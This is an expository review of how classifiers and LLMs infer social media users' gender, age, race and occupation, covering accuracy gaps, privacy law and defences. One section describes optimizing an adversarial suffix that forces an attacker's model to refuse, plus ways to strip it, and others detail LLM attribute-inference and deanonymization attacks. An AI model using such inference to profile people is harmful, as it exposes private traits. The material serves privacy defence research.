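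A program can be more accurate for some groups than for others even when it predicts something other than gender. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, trained a classifier to predict which of the ten largest US metropolitan areas people lived in from the words they used. Among users with similar numbers of tweets, it was more accurate for men than for women, and for people over 30 than for younger people. Older men often mentioned local places and sports teams, which identify a city better than the slang younger people use. A public health study that located users this way would therefore locate young women less accurately.

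The researchers inferred users' age and gender from first names and words, so they may have mistaken some women who wrote about local teams for men, which would exaggerate the gap. But the results were broadly similar when they used names alone.

### Errors by large language models

LLMs have not removed these differences. GPT models correctly inferred gender from names alone for 94 percent of the 263 X users in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, race for 69 percent and age band for 35 percent. They got all three right for only 23 percent. Most of the errors about race involved Asian and Hispanic users. The GPT models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* were also less accurate at inferring women's age and class than men's.

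Models also differ in whom they decline to label. Pipal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It gave a usable answer for 82 percent of Hispanic voters but only about a third of white voters and a quarter of Black voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91 percent of the voters, but only 79 percent of its labels were correct, compared with 89 percent of Haiku's. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

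A system can be unfair even if its overall error rates are equal across groups. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested programs that identify which of several suspects wrote a text. Gender, age and native language made no measurable difference to the results when the true author was among the suspects, but when the true author was missing, the programs tended to choose someone who shared one of these characteristics with the author. An investigator who left the true author off the list would therefore be more likely to accuse an innocent person of the same age or gender.

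### Using inferred labels to detect discrimination

The best argument for inferring gender is that discrimination is hard to detect without it. Platforms and journals often have no record of people's gender, so auditors cannot identify the groups they need to compare.

In some audits, an inferred label is the right measure. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of a study of whether journals treat authors with East Asian names worse. Reviewers and editors react to the name they see, so what they infer from it matters more than how the author identifies. This reasoning does not apply to a study of how many women a field employs.

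If classification errors are independent of the outcome, an audit will usually find real discrimination but understate it. Suppose a platform recommends 10 percent of men's posts and 6 percent of women's, women and men post equally often, and a classifier labels 85 percent of each group correctly. The measured rates will be 9.4 and 6.6 percent, a gap of 2.8 points instead of 4. Finding a gap is therefore stronger evidence of discrimination than finding none is of equal treatment.

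Pipal and colleagues measured the loss with real data. In their sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of white voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When race was inferred from names, the gap shrank to between about 18 and 34 points, depending on the tool. A method called BIRDiE, which uses each person's probability of belonging to each group and models race and party together, produced an estimate within three points of the actual gap. It assumes that names contain no further information about party once race and location are known. The researchers know of no method that has been tested in this way for gender.

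Text-based audits have a more serious problem, because the classifier and the system under audit may respond to the same words. In an invented example, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women write formally, a recommender shows only formal posts, and a classifier labels every formal writer "male". If each person writes one post, men write 60 percent of the posts shown, but the inferred labels exaggerate the inequality by putting their share at 100 percent.

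Two audits of LLMs that select posts for a feed obtained their demographic labels differently. *Polarization by Default* used labels inferred by other language models. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, by the same researchers, instead used survey answers from 1,000 X users and criticised inferred labels as noisy and potentially circular. Its recommenders saw only the text of the posts and favoured those about news and social issues. These made up 15 percent of posts by users aged 18 to 24 and 49 percent of posts by users aged 65 and over, so the oldest authors gained visibility. A classifier would probably have used the same topics to infer the users' ages.

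Checking a result with several tools helps only if the tools fail on different people. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) compared four ways of inferring gender from names and argues that their agreement shows its gender findings do not depend on one method. But two of the tools it describes, gender-guesser and Genderize.io, recognise far fewer Eastern names than Western ones, so their agreement provides little evidence about the people whom both leave out.

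### Asking people instead

Self-reports avoid the circularity and can include any gender. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* calls them the best option for both accuracy and ethics, but not feasible for large historical studies. For example, researchers studying a century of articles cannot survey everyone who wrote them. Samples may also be too small to study minorities, as in the recommender audit, which had only 17 Asian participants.

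Public self-descriptions are easier to collect but come from a selective group. *What are Your Pronouns?* studied more than two billion tweets and found that pronoun declarations were increasing. "She" was the most common choice, followed by "he" and a smaller but considerable number of non-binary pronouns. Men probably outnumber women on Twitter, so women seem more likely to declare their pronouns. Counting only users who declare them would therefore overstate the proportion of women on the platform.

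A platform can ask all its users for their gender, but it then has to use their answers. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023) cites a finding that Meta offered non-binary options but internally recoded users by the gender it thought they had been assigned at birth. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which is mainly about systems that classify faces, argues for letting people correct their labels. This could work on a platform that shows users what it has inferred, but it doesn't help people in a research data set who never learn that anyone has labelled them.

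### Declining to answer

Researchers can also keep only a classifier's high-confidence labels. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but it can distort the results if confidence differs between groups. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that requiring higher confidence from name services made the remaining labels more accurate but left out more people from Asian countries. The overall error rate rose when unlabelled names were counted as errors.

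Pipal and colleagues tested 10,000 Chinese names, half of which belonged mostly to women. Haiku correctly labelled only 10.4 percent of that half as female and Gemini 40.8 percent, but both models labelled even fewer names as male. By the study's figures, female labels made up about 69 percent of those Haiku assigned and about 82 percent of those Gemini assigned. A researcher who dropped the unlabelled names would therefore greatly overestimate the share of women.

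Missing answers can also bias comparisons. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters in the whole sample. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the gap was 10.3 years according to Haiku's labels. Using a second tool to label the voters Haiku had skipped almost eliminated this error. The two tools together still understated the gap in party registration by about half, because filling in missing labels does not correct wrong ones.

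Letting a classifier abstain when it is uncertain does little to prevent the errors it makes with high confidence. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* used survey answers to set confidence thresholds at which a name-based tool mislabelled none of the women and men. People then judged the faculty members whose names were too ambiguous for the tool. The procedure still misclassified all 15 non-binary respondents. The human judges had recognised three of them as non-binary, but the tool had already labelled those three as women or men from their names.

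## Privacy harms and the law

Correct labels can harm people too. Someone may have a good reason to leave her age and job off her profile, and anyone who infers them overrides her decision.

### Why consent does not cover inference

Privacy settings control who can see a post, a birthday or a list of friends, but not what a reader can work out from several posts together. Suppose a user complains about a hook turn, jokes about student rents and mentions a night shift on a ward. Together, these remarks suggest that she is a student nurse in Melbourne. She chose to publish the remarks, but she never shared that fact, so nobody asked for her consent to use it.

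She also could not have judged the risk when she posted. The Reddit users GPT-4 profiled wrote their comments years before such models existed.

Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, distinguish two kinds of privacy breach. In identity disclosure, somebody works out which person a record belongs to. In attribute disclosure, which others call an attribute inference attack, somebody learns a new fact about a person. Removing names often fails to prevent even identity disclosure. For example, Netflix once released film ratings by 500,000 subscribers without their names, and researchers matched records to profiles on the film site IMDb.

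An attacker can sometimes learn an attribute of a person without knowing which record is theirs. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others in its identifying details. Suppose a published table contains ten women in their thirties from one town, including Ana, and all ten are nurses. Nobody can tell which row is Ana's, but anyone who knows she is in the table can infer her job.

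Differential privacy is a stronger safeguard, which usually works by adding random noise to published results. For any set of possible results, it guarantees that

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without it)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including one person's data makes any result at most about 11 percent more likely. This limits only what their participation can reveal. If 100,000 other users share their ages, a program can learn which words go with which ages and use this to estimate the person's age from their posts, even if they refused to take part.

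Users who post nothing can still be profiled from their connections, which often reveal age in particular, and from the ads they see. *When Ads Become Profiles* used more than 435,000 ad impressions that 891 Australian Facebook users had donated through a browser plugin. The researchers simulated an attacker whose browser extension, such as a coupon finder, already has permission to read web pages. An LLM could infer attributes such as party preference from the ads, and even a single browsing session provided useful evidence. People who install a coupon finder agree to let it read the page, but few would expect it to infer their political preferences.

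### Harms of correct and incorrect guesses

A correct guess can out a gay person, help a fraudster choose victims or help a government find its critics. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such guesses are possible. Harm is harder to document, because victims may never learn that anyone made an inference about them.

One well-known case of outing involved phone data instead of posts. In 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, linked commercially available app data to the phone of Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference. It reported signs that he had regularly used Grindr, a gay dating app, and he resigned.

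Earlier audits cited in *When Ads Become Profiles* also found unequal treatment in advertising, with platforms showing ads to demographically skewed audiences even when advertisers chose neutral settings. In 2022 Meta removed options for targeting people by sensitive categories such as health causes and sexual orientation, but the skew remained because the software that delivers ads still learns who responds to them. If the ads are for jobs or housing, some groups may hear about fewer opportunities even though no advertiser intended it.

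Many other warnings describe possible harms. Beigi and Liu list government persecution and targeted fraud among the risks of social media data, and *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* warns of state-sponsored influence campaigns. A briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gives the hypothetical example of a courier company that notices an employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic, infers a health condition and takes it into account when deciding on promotions.

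Some of these harms would not require very accurate guesses. In an invented example, 10 percent of a platform's users are over 65, and a fraudster uses an age classifier to build a list on which 30 percent are. Most people on the list are still 65 or younger, but messages cost almost nothing to send, and each one is three times as likely to reach someone over 65 as a message sent to a random user.

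Incorrect guesses cause different problems. X has misgendered users in documented cases, and an age check can wrongly place an adult under restrictions meant for teenagers. An investigator who trusts a wrong estimate might pursue an innocent person, though this harm is only predicted. As with age checks, correcting a mistake can require people to give up some privacy. For example, a man whom a platform wrongly classifies as gay can correct the record only by telling the platform something about his sexuality.

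More accurate classifiers would reduce the harm from wrong guesses but increase the harm from correct ones, so greater accuracy alone does not make inference safer.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences drawn from their own conversations. Participants loaded their chat histories into a tool that extracted facts from their messages, then used an LLM to draw conclusions they had not stated. For example, if someone asked for help with a sick note and mentioned another fever, the tool might infer an ongoing health problem.

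Participants each rated 12 inferences on scales from 1 to 5, except for one who rated 11, giving 215 rated inferences in total. Each participant chose six that stood out to them, and the tool added the ones it ranked most sensitive among the rest.

The 18 participants were generally more curious than upset. Their comfort ratings averaged 3.97, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman responded to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she had not expected her conversations to reveal it.

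Participants were much more likely to be uncomfortable with wrong inferences than with accurate ones. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate (9 percent) and 22 of the approximately 34 they considered inaccurate (roughly two-thirds), a total calculated from the study's percentages. In one case, the tool mistook a detail in a pasted job description for a fact about the user, and in another it treated a single request as a habit.

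Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know, often because the inferences concerned parts of their lives unrelated to why they used ChatGPT.

Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings cannot show which mattered more. In interviews, participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform but had no such agreement with advertisers or outside tools.

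The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People willing to load their chats into a research tool may also worry less about privacy than most. But the tool was designed to select sensitive inferences, which probably lowered average comfort.

The low ratings for advertisers and outside tools are probably the better guide to how social media users would react to strangers collecting their posts. X's own position is closer to ChatGPT's. According to X's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), the company infers users' age range, languages and interests from their posts and activity.

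### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, even if it is already public. An inferred age attached to an account is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. An organisation that makes such an inference needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. People can ask to see what an organisation has inferred about them and ask to have mistakes corrected.

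Automatically inferring a person's attributes usually counts as profiling. The ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* quotes the definition, which covers any automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include economic situation, which clearly covers estimates of income, as well as work performance, health and interests. Age and gender are not among the examples, but the words "in particular" before the list show that it is incomplete.

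Stricter rules protect the special categories of data in Article 9:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone
- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

Organisations may not process special categories of personal data, which include religion and union membership, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age, gender and occupation are not special categories, so the ordinary rules apply to them. But the occupation "imam" reveals a religion, and "union organiser" suggests union membership.

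The EU Court of Justice considered such indirect evidence in case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022. A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the applicant had failed to file a declaration and was challenging the penalty. The Lithuanian court asked whether Article 9 covers data that could "disclose indirectly" sensitive information, as Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains.

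Pinsent Masons' *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be ‘special category’ data* reports that the court ruled that special category data includes sensitive facts someone can reach by comparison or deduction. In this case, a spouse's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

To make that deduction, a reader who sees the names of two married men must first infer that both are men, usually from their first names. Gender is not a special category of data, but combining two people's genders with the fact that they are married reveals information about their sexual orientation, which is.

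In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the organisation was not trying to obtain it. A wrong guess about someone's religion is therefore covered. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but this is hard to apply to inferences, since the person published only the post from which the inference was drawn.

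The 2022 ruling does not set a minimum probability for the inference. If any possible inference counted, nearly every long posting history would be special category data, because a capable LLM could probably find some clue to the author's politics or health. A narrower reading would be easier to apply but would leave organisations to decide which clues are strong enough.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

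In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) explains that the draft would have kept the extra protection only for data that directly reveals a sensitive trait.

The Commission dropped this change to the scope of sensitive data from its official proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

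The proposal still included another change, which would make data's status as personal depend on whether the organisation holding it could identify the people concerned. A company with a table of inferred ages under scrambled usernames might then fall outside the GDPR if it had no realistic way to unscramble them, even if another company could. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes the definition of personal data as a red line for the data protection authorities, which published a joint opinion in February 2026.

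Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data.

The same position may still make inference with LLMs easier to justify. noyb, an Austrian privacy group campaigning against the position, argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The position does refer to people's existing right to object.

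None of this is law yet. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed over 1,000 amendments from MEPs.

### Limits on advertising and US state laws

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Article 28 bans all ads based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Platforms can still target ads to adults by inferred gender or occupation, subject to the GDPR, and neither article restricts inferences made for other purposes.

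X's own policy, *Targeting of Sensitive Categories*, goes slightly further and forbids targeting based on "gender identities other than cisgender" and negative financial status, neither of which is a special category under the GDPR.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people's rights over inferences depend on which state they live in. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to create a profile of someone's characteristics or preferences. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask, including those drawn from public information. The act covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not normally apply to university researchers.

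Colorado's privacy rules have a separate category for "sensitive data inferences", such as guesses about religion or sexual orientation, and generally require consent to use them. Virginia's law excludes public information from personal data and does not explicitly mention inferences, so it is less clear whether the law protects an age inferred from public posts.

### X's rules for developers

X's *Restricted use cases* bars developers who use X's API from inferring, or storing inferences about, a user's health, negative financial status, politics, race or ethnicity, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, union membership or crimes. A study that stored a predicted race or party for each account would break the current rules. Developers may analyse the listed traits in aggregate if they store no usernames or other personal data. Age, gender and occupation are not on the list, but an estimate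 that someone is poor might count as negative financial status.

Even labelling users by age may break X's rules, because its *Restricted use cases* page also prohibits "individual profiling" without defining it. The summary in X's *Developer Agreement* prohibits profiling only "without consent". *Restricted use cases* bans using X's data to train "a foundation or frontier model" other than X's chatbot Grok, but the summary bans using it to train any machine learning model except Grok, which would rule out even a small gender classifier.

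X also limits how developers link accounts to outside records, such as the voter files Barberá used. Without a user's consent, developers may use only public data or information that the user gave them directly, and only in ways the user would reasonably expect. Voter files may count as public data, but many voters would be surprised to learn that a researcher had matched their voter records to their accounts.

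X can suspend developers who break these rules, but someone who asks a web-browsing LLM about a username may not have signed a developer agreement. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* recommends that LLM companies restrict this ability in public products and keep it available to verified researchers.

### Public posts in research

US rules on research with human subjects mainly protect people whom researchers interact with or whose private information they obtain, so studies of public posts often need no consent. Because the rules apply according to what information researchers collect, a study of public posts can fall outside them even if the researchers infer something private from those posts.

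Alizadeh's group argues that it could study web-browsing LLMs without new consent from its survey participants, who had consented to an earlier study. It says that observing public behaviour poses minimal risk and that it never interacted with the users. It also argues that the models' guesses added no information, because the participants had already stated their age, gender, class and politics. One researcher, who owned the survey data, ran the queries and gave the others only scrambled usernames.

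The argument that no information is added holds when testing the method, but not in its main use, which is to label people whose attributes are unknown. Scrambling the usernames hid the participants' identities from the other researchers but not from OpenAI, whose models received the real usernames with questions about each person's age or politics.

The group also points out that X's terms allow it to train Grok on public posts, so LLMs have probably seen the material already. This argument is weak because accepting a platform's terms is not the same as agreeing to take part in a study.

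Contextual integrity, a theory that Monteiro and colleagues used in designing their study, holds that information comes with expectations about who will receive it and for what purpose. Someone who posts publicly about a night shift may expect friends and strangers to read the post, but not expect a program to combine it with 500 others to estimate her income. Under this stricter view, researchers need a better justification than the fact that the posts are public.

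Requiring consent from everyone would rule out most large studies. Researchers could not realistically ask all 3.2 million users in the population study by Wang and colleagues, and the users who consented would not be a representative sample. The case for proceeding without consent is strongest when researchers publish only totals for large groups and delete the individual labels. It is much weaker when they infer something that could put a person in danger, or publish labels that others can trace to an account.

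## Ways to hide attributes and how well they work

Users who do not want strangers to infer their age or job from public posts can change the posts to reveal less. Most tools for this rewrite text before the user publishes it. Researchers usually test them by counting how often an LLM still infers the attribute correctly from the rewritten text.

### Removing names and numbers

Redaction software replaces explicit identifiers, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, with labels or asterisks. It misses clues that take some knowledge to interpret. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of a comment by someone who saw the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

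Removing only some of the clues to an attribute may not hide it at all. If someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are now 25, deleting either fact leaves their age easy to work out from the other.

The group tested Microsoft's Azure redaction service on 426 Reddit profiles from its 2023 study. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3 percent from the redacted ones. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) reports a smaller effect on comments by synthetic authors, where the service lowered the accuracy of GLM-5, a 2026 model, from 62.0 to 61.0 percent.

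Conventional software also misses many facts that people state outright. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a study of what attackers can learn about real users, conventional software found 171 of 736 such facts, while an LLM found 711. The comparison excluded another 252 facts that the LLM had inferred, because the conventional tools could not have found them.

### Disguising a writing style

Style obfuscation changes a text's wording to remove the cues a classifier uses. In the naive Bayes example, the user who had written a heart, "love" and "Googl" had an 80 percent probability of being a woman. Deleting the heart lowers that to about 45 percent and changes the prediction to "male". Replacing "love" with a neutral word lowers it only to 69 percent.

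*The Case for Being Average* (2017) explains that an obfuscated text has to hide the style, keep the meaning and look natural. A program by the same researchers hid authors better than any other in a 2016 competition, but its output sounded less natural. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes other early programs that expanded contractions or translated a text from English into German, then French, then back into English. A review, *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), concluded that people can disguise their style by hand but that doing it fully automatically is harder.

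In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021), Emmery and colleagues tried a more selective method on Twitter gender classifiers. Their program replaces the words that help a classifier most with substitutes suggested by a language model. Users normally can't see the classifier an attacker will use, so the program tests its changes on its own classifier. The substitutions could push accuracy below chance, but they worked less well against an unfamiliar classifier. Checking that the substitutes preserved the meaning made them less effective at hiding gender, and people still noticed some of the edits.

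Disguised users are safest when a gender classifier's accuracy is 50 percent, the level of chance. If accuracy fell to a hypothetical 30 percent, an attacker who knew this could reverse every answer and be right for 70 percent of these users.

One way to try to hide attributes is to give everyone a similar style. *Style Pooling* (Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) rewrote texts either to keep only the features that all groups share or to add features typical of every group. If women used more hearts and men more links, the first version would remove both and the second would include both. The main aim was fairness, for example in hiring, where the style of a job application might reveal the applicant's gender.

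Style obfuscation does little against an attacker who relies on content. A nurse can remove every emoticon from her posts and still reveal her job by mentioning a night shift on the ward. In the test by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, a program that only paraphrased the comments lowered the attacker's accuracy from 62.0 to 53.8 percent.

### One model guesses and another rewrites

Staab and colleagues used an LLM attacker to find the clues that reveal an author's attributes. In each round, one model infers the attributes and identifies the details it relied on, and a second model removes those details or makes them vaguer. The first model then repeats the inference on the new version without seeing the old one. This continues until the attacker can no longer infer anything or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

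With GPT-4 in both roles, the attacker's accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell from 86.7 percent to 45.3 percent after three rounds and 41.6 percent after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without the explanations, accuracy after five rounds was about ten points higher.

The group also asked 50 people to judge 200 rewritten synthetic comments. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Judgement | Azure redaction | GPT-4, one round | GPT-4, two rounds | GPT-4, three rounds |
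|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Each round removes more of the meaning, but even after three rounds people much preferred the LLM's version to the redacted one.

Precise facts are easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker named the right city in 1.3 percent of cases but the right country in 46.1 percent. Some attributes can also be guessed with hardly any evidence. A random guess at sex is right half the time, and the topic of a post can improve those odds. In some cases, the attacker still guessed "female" for a comment about lipstick after the rewriting had removed every mention of the author's sex.

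The 2026 test compared several defences on comments by synthetic authors. GRASP is a version of the loop that runs on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the user's own computer. During training, it wrote eight versions of each comment and learned to prefer those that left an attacker least confident while keeping the text usable. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in percent, along with a usefulness score from an LLM judge, where the original text scores 100:

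| Defence | All eight attributes | Age | Gender | Occupation | Income | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 76.2 | 88.3 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 100 |
| Azure redaction | 61.0 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 95.1 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 | 16.7 | 49.0 | 88.0 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 6.9 | 60.7 | 81.5 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 53.6 | 68.3 |

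Occupation was the easiest of these four attributes to hide, probably because inferring it often depends on a few specific words. None of the defences did much to hide income. There are only a few income levels, so an attacker can often guess the right one.

The most private setting also changes the meaning of comments so much that many users would not want to post the results. The rewritten comments scored 98 out of 100 for readability but only 42 for keeping the meaning, compared with about 76 for the loop with Claude. The usefulness score partly hides this loss because it averages readability, meaning and the absence of invented content.

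### Making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences. The first, TRACE, refines the loop between the attacker and the rewriting model. It gives the rewriting model a list of the words that a language model attends to most when inferring an attribute, along with the attacker's step-by-step reasoning. The rewriting model may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I", because its instructions forbid inventing facts.

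In one example, a James Bond fan called himself "a bloke in Montreal". TRACE rewrote this as "a person in a city", and the attacker's guess of his gender changed from male to female. TRACE also replaced the mentions of Bond and Sean Connery with "those famous movies", so readers could no longer tell which movies the comment was about.

The second defence, RPS, leaves the user's words alone and adds a string of text, called a suffix, that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. Refusals often begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the program looks for a suffix with a high value of

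score = log P(first word is "I") + 5 × log P(second word is "cannot" or "apologize", given "I")

The method starts from a handwritten phrase, replaces a few pieces of it at random and keeps any change that raises the score. It works on the first word until the probability of "I" reaches 80 percent, then on the second until the probability of a refusal word reaches 55 percent. It needs the model's word probabilities, so the group used it only on open models.

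The table shows the attacker's accuracy in percent on synthetic conversations, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting:

| Attacker | No defence | Staab's loop | TRACE | Suffix alone | TRACE and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 26.3 | 23.8 | – | – |

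Nearly all of the most impressive results come from the suffix. TRACE was only slightly better than the older loop here, and slightly worse against GPT-4o. Its advantage was clearer on real Reddit comments, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 30.0 percent after TRACE and 41.4 percent after the loop. But judging by the percentages, this test probably had only about 70 questions, so the difference is eight answers.

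An attacker can also guess whenever the model refuses, and so can still be right when the model's accuracy is zero. The group's stricter measure, which adds the expected number of lucky guesses, gives 13.5 percent for Llama 3.1 instead of 0. For gender alone, it would give about 50 percent.

Attackers can also remove the suffix. When GPT-4o first deleted any odd-looking text, accuracy rose from 1.7 to 23.6 percent for Llama 2 and from 0 to 33.9 percent for Llama 3.1. A suffix may stop a careless attacker who uses a known open model, but it is much weaker against one who expects it. Human readers would also see the suffix at the end of every post.

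Some models start to refuse but then answer anyway. For one of these, Qwen2.5, Yan and colleagues searched for a suffix that produced a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This reduced accuracy from 57.5 to 10.3 percent. But an attacker who recognised the trick could reverse the answer, because there were only two genders to choose from.

### How well people protect themselves

Users who edit their own posts must first notice what the posts reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 people in the United States. Each participant read four short comments by synthetic authors and rated how likely it was that an LLM could infer each of eight attributes. Participants did not know that only one attribute per comment was inferable.

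On average, participants recognised the inferable attribute 48 percent of the time. Random ratings would have scored 40 percent, because two of the five possible ratings counted as recognising it. About 8 percent of participants recognised all four attributes, compared with 2.6 percent expected by chance, but 14 percent recognised none, about what chance would produce. Participants recognised location and relationship status more than 60 percent of the time, but occupation only 21 percent. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

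The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. An LLM could no longer infer the attribute from 28 percent of the rewritten comments. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, hid it in 50 percent of comments. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information, hid it in 24 percent when it replaced details with labels and 12 percent when it made them vaguer, counting only the 78 percent of comments in which it found something to change. If the other comments count as failures, the rates are about 19 and 9 percent.

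Successful edits removed the detail that gave the attribute away. One comment began "MBA felt right", and changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid the writer's qualification. Another participant deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which didn't hide it. Changing a taxi driver's phrase "driving them around" to giving people "rides" left the job just as obvious.

Participants sometimes hid attributes better than ChatGPT did. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, ChatGPT removed the palace's name but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the LLM still inferred Munich. One participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" haunted by an executed man, which kept the LLM from inferring the city.

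Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewritten comments, chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, paraphrasing worked in 37 percent of the comments that used it, while replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67 percent.

The 28 percent success rate probably overstates how well people would do on their own, because the researchers had told participants what to hide. If people notice 48 percent of risks and fix 28 percent of those they notice, they prevent about 13 percent of inferences. But the comments were about invented strangers, and people might be more careful with facts about themselves.

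### Stronger attackers and old posts

A defence that works against one model may fail against another. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised only the attacker's correct guesses, their program learned to reword clues just enough to mislead the small model used in training. The stronger model used for testing could still interpret many of the clues, and its accuracy on a harder set of comments was 43.0 percent instead of 37.7. They therefore penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, so that the program had to remove the clues.

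Attackers can adapt too. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* cites a case in which a program for identifying authors became resistant to an obfuscation tool after retraining. Users also can't easily update a disguise after publishing it, while an attacker can save the post and try again with a newer model.

An attacker may also look beyond the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests rewriting against AI agents that search the web, and its results suggest that resistance depends mainly on how wide a range of details the tool hides. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a system received part of a Reddit user's history and had to find another part, written at least a year earlier or later, among 10,000 candidates. When the researchers kept only its most confident matches, 99 percent of which were right,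 it still identified about a third of the users. Disguising age in one account is of little use if an attacker can link it to another that states the person's age.

Users can limit rewriting to their most revealing posts, which could save money. Khan and colleagues found that deleting the few posts their system cited lowered its success much more than deleting the same number of random posts. Staab's group put the cost of the most expensive version of its rewriting method at under 3.5 cents per comment per round. At that price, five rounds would cost up to about $79 for 450 comments and about $2 for only the 12 or so most revealing. But the same clue may occur in posts the system did not cite, and editing a post does not change copies that others have already saved.

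Rewriting posts also does nothing about the evidence in a user's name, picture and connections.

Anonymising tools have to read the original text, so if a tool runs on a company's servers, users must send that company what they want to hide. Local models avoid this. In Staab's tests, Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, performed almost as well as GPT-4. GRASP needs much less computing power but takes about 14 seconds per round for each comment.

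### What platforms and model providers can do

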